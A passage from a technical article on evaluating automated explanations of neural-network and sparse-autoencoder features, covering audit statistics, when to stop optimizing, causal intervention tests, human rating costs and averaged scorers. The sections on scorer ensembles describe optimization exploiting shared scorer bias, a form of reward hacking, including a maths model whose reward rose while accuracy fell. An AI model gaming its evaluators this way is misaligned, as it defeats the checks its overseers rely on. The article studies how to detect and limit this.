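Finally, researchers should reproduce some published activation values before computing activations on new texts. Chen's first attempt left out the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and the median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.082. Adding the token raised the correlation to 0.978.

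### An audit of 200 features

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether 25 revised attempts give better labels than the best of 25 independent attempts. Each method produces one final label for each of 200 random features. A held-out detection scorer then measures each label's balanced accuracy on the reporting texts.

The researcher subtracts one score from the other for each feature. Suppose these paired differences average 0.04 in favor of revision and have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the average is

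0.20 / √200 ≈ 0.014

The gap of 0.04 is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.012 to 0.068. Revision probably helps by this measure, but the benefit could be very small.

With 50 features, the same gap would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero and could easily be chance. A sample of 200 is a reasonable minimum for a true gap of 0.04, since it would give a statistically significant result about 80% of the time. To test a gap of 0.02 equally reliably, the researcher would need 800 features.

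Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because some features are easier to explain than others. Suppose each method had labelled a different group of 200 features, and scores varied between features with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error would be 0.25 × √(2/200), or 0.025, and the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors.

The audit supports claims about the two methods but not about individual features. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, average detection scores on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the ten highest-scoring features in one draw of examples overlapped with the top ten in another draw only about as much as randomly chosen features would.

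Anyone who wants to rank individual features should therefore repeat the scoring on several draws. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest requiring that at least half of the variation in scores come from lasting differences between features, and that the top features in two draws overlap at least twice as much as chance predicts. They also ask researchers to report the text collection, the number of activating examples and how those were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability. For optimized labels, researchers should also report the number of tries and every scorer that influenced the choice.

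A larger audit would reduce only the sampling error, not any bias in the held-out scorer.

### When to stop optimizing

A researcher can decide how far to optimize by plotting the gains on the training scorer and the held-out scorer against the number of candidates or training steps. Optimization should stop where the held-out curve flattens, even if the training curve is still rising.

Raw scores from two scorers are on different scales, so a rise of 0.1 in correlation and a rise of 0.1 in balanced accuracy can represent very different improvements. Gains can be compared by dividing each one by the standard deviation of that scorer's scores among unselected candidates for the same feature, or by using ranks. If the training score were unrelated to the held-out score, the candidate with the highest training score out of 25 would have an average rank of 13 on the held-out scorer.

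The following results are invented, and both gains are in standard deviations.

| Candidates | Gain on training scorer | Gain on held-out scorer | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.02 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The researcher should stop at 16 candidates. Using 32 barely raises the score from the held-out scorer, and using 64 seems to make the labels worse.

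Under the normal model of best-of-k selection, the gains on the selection scorer and the held-out scorer both grow in proportion to the expected maximum of k draws, so the ratio of held-out gain to selection gain stays constant at some value below 1. A smaller held-out gain is therefore not a warning sign in itself. If the ratio falls as k increases, that suggests the highest-scoring labels are unusual in some way, as in Gans's example, where one rare candidate was overrated.

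For best-of-k, this curve takes little compute to produce. The researcher generates 64 candidates once, finds the winner among the first 4, the first 8 and so on, and runs the held-out scorer only on those winners. For a trained explainer, the researcher saves copies of the model during training and scores labels from each copy.

Using the held-out curve to decide when to stop makes it part of the optimization. If five settings were equally good and their averages had independent errors of 0.014, the highest-scoring one would look 0.016 better than it is. Scoring on fresh texts removes this overestimate but not the held-out scorer's bias. A team that uses the same held-out scorer to choose the number of candidates, the prompt and the explainer will gradually favor labels that score well because of that bias. The final report then needs a scorer or a group of readers that had no influence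 on these choices.

### Labels that predict activity but not effect

In 2023, Huang and colleagues audited 300 explanations from the 0.6% of neurons on which GPT-4's explanations had scored highest. The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50, and F1-score of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1-score of zero, so the explanations did contain information about their own neurons.

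Within this group, however, a higher GPT-4 score did not indicate a better explanation, because its correlation with the F1-score was −0.1. All 300 scores were at least 0.8, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, but a reader who looks only at the most confident labels is working within the same range.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their explanations implied. They illustrate the method with a model that completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. A researcher would run the model on that sentence but replace the chosen neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should then answer 2001.

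The tasks included converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tenses and recalling capital cities. The researchers swapped the activations of groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or locations. On most tasks, swapping these activations changed the answer about as often as swapping those of random neurons. Neurons with explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen for being active on the relevant words. This last group had an advantage because the researchers chose it using the test inputs.

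Bad labels only partly explain the poor results. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron reliably changed the answer as expected. Even the best-chosen groups contained hundreds of neurons, so a label could correctly describe one neuron's activity even if changing that neuron had no visible effect.

Later studies, mostly of sparse autoencoder features, still find this gap. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that intervening on a feature with a stronger statistical link to an output does not necessarily change that output more. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that amplifying a feature has different effects on different prompts, sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Intervention tests therefore need to cover many prompts.

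It also needs a careful edit. An autoencoder represents the subject model's activation h as

h = b + Dz + e

where b is a constant, z lists the features' activations, D contains their directions and e is the reconstruction error. Suppose a researcher changes z to z′ and puts b + Dz′ back into the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that this also removes e, so the measured effect mixes two changes. Adding D(z′ − z) to the original h leaves the error in place and isolates the change in the feature.

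Steering a feature can produce an activation unlike anything the model normally produces. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* found that, in its data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. *From Input to Output* (2026) reduces one source of artificiality by intervening only in contexts where the feature is already active. It then records which next tokens become more or less likely.

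A measured effect of zero can also mislead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small artificial network in which the autoencoder had found a feature's direction with the sign reversed. Steering in that direction pushed the output below zero, and the network replaces negative outputs with zero, so the measured effect was 0.0. Testing both directions would have revealed the mistake.

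An intervention result should be reported alongside the activation scores, not averaged with them, because a label such as "mentions of cities" can be entirely right about what activates a feature without indicating what the feature does.

### What human readers cost

In a crowdsourced evaluation of neuron explanations for two image models, human judgments cost $2.16 per explanation. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers earned $0.05 for each page of 15 images, which took about 15 seconds. A fee of $0.01 per page brought the cost to $0.004 per judgment, and three workers judged each of 180 images for every explanation. At that rate, testing five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each model would cost about $2,160.

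The researchers used an image-recognition model, SigLIP, to choose images likely to fit the explanation or activate the neuron, since most random images do neither. In simulated tests on concepts that SigLIP recognized almost perfectly, this reduced the error in the estimated score from 68% to 9%. On concepts it barely recognized, the error was still about 27%.

They also tried using SigLIP's guesses to correct the workers' mistakes. The highest-scoring method, from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, also uses SigLIP to find explanations. On one of the two image models, it led the next method by 0.008 with the workers' answers alone and by 0.088 with SigLIP's guesses included. SigLIP may have removed noise that had hidden a real difference, or it may have favored explanations it had helped to find. Either way, a model used to correct human ratings should be different from the explainer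 and the training scorer.

Judging text takes longer. If a reader needs 30 seconds to choose between two excerpts, having three readers test two labels for each of 200 features would take ten hours of reader time. At about the same hourly rate and proportional fee, this would cost $144, so price is a weak reason to skip the human check in a small audit.

A sample of that size would also make it easier to detect smaller differences between explainers. In *SAEExplainer*'s human test, the trained explainer led Claude by only about 1.4 standard errors, assuming all judgments were independent. With 200 features instead of 50, the same percentage lead would be about 2.9 standard errors.

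Readers need clear instructions on how to judge vague wording. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contained "related to". An explanation about pizza "and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings, so careful readers could disagree. Crowd workers may also prefer simple labels to accurate technical ones, so features about programming or medicine need readers who know the field.

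### Averaging several scorers

Optimizing against the average of several scorers is a natural response when one scorer is easy to exploit. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an explainer against five simulators of human decisions. The explanations were hints, such as advice to look for a certain kind of phrase, to help people judge whether a person or an AI had written a short text.

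The team collected 21,263 decisions from people who had seen a text and a hint. It then trained five small networks to predict those decisions and rewarded the explainer when their average prediction favored the right answer. All five networks used the same data and the same frozen language model to represent the text, and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data.

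In a separate trial with 693 people, readers of the resulting hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for hints trained on decisions simulated by a language model and 51.0% for hints trained on an AI judge's preferences. The optimization therefore helped real readers. The trial can't show whether using five simulators contributed to this, because none of its four conditions used only one.

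The experiment shows why a machine reader is a poor substitute for a person. When the language model acted as a participant, it judged 76.4% of texts correctly, compared with 51.3% for people in the original data. It could already recognize AI-written text, so its decisions revealed little about which hints people needed.

The value of extra scorers depends on how much their biases have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of scorers. If J scorers have equally large biases with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

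J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to the earlier example of choosing among 25 candidates, but with scores averaged across five scorers. The scorers all read the same texts, so luck has the same standard deviation as before.

| Correlation between biases | Effective number of scorers | Gain in quality | Undeserved gain from bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.269 | 0.024 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.254 | 0.059 |
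| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.242 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.236 | 0.105 |

With a correlation of 0.8, five scorers are little better than one. Even an unlimited number would reduce the undeserved gain only to 0.087.

Checking for disagreement among the scorers doesn't reveal this problem, because scorers with identical biases always agree. Averaging their scores also achieves nothing in that case. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scorers' outputs alone can detect a shared error without further assumptions. If every scorer overrates a label by 0.1, their scores are the same as if the label were 0.1 better.

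Measuring the scorers' shared error requires an outside standard, which has its own errors. If a researcher treats one stronger scorer as the truth, any random error in it looks like an error that all the other scorers share. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards with independent errors, such as an exact test and a human rating, solve this problem. For feature labels, the real activations already provide the exact test, so the remaining shared errors come from how the scorers read a label and which texts they see.

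Experiments with reward models support the calculation. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them was used to pick the highest-scoring of many answers, the others built on the same pretrained model also overrated that answer, while those built on different ones rated it clearly lower.

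Ensembles worked better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. Some faults persisted with every ensemble. Optimizing for factual accuracy made summaries too short, optimizing for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers.

An ensemble that works at first can also fail with more optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, using rewards from several evaluators. The model's accuracy improved early in training, then declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising. An ensemble is a reasonable training scorer, but it still needs a held-out check and a stopping rule.

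### Features with a known meaning

A researcher can measure a label's quality directly only when the feature's meaning is known in advance. This is the case for OpenAI's artificial neurons, which Lee and colleagues used to compare prompts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* built 80 artificial features that respond strongly to one kind of scene, moderately to another and not at all to a third. Each feature has a correct explanation and a false one that swaps the strong and moderate cases.

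The test was whether a scorer gave the correct one of two explanations the higher score. It is deliberately hard for yes-or-no scorers, since both explanations are right about which scenes activate the feature. DAME, a scorer that accounts for activation strength, received 42 percentage points more credit than yes-or-no detection and 76 points more than a version of fuzzing. If ties counted as half, that version of fuzzing received at most 24% of the credit, below the 50% expected from guessing.

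Artificial features could also test the optimizer. A researcher could write a small program that is active only on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", hide it among the audit's 200 features, and run the whole process on it. If the winning label scores higher than the true description, the optimizer has found an error in the scorer, and the researcher can read the label to see what kind of error it is. Real features are often messier than such a program, so finding no errors this way would be much weaker evidence about the scorer than finding one.
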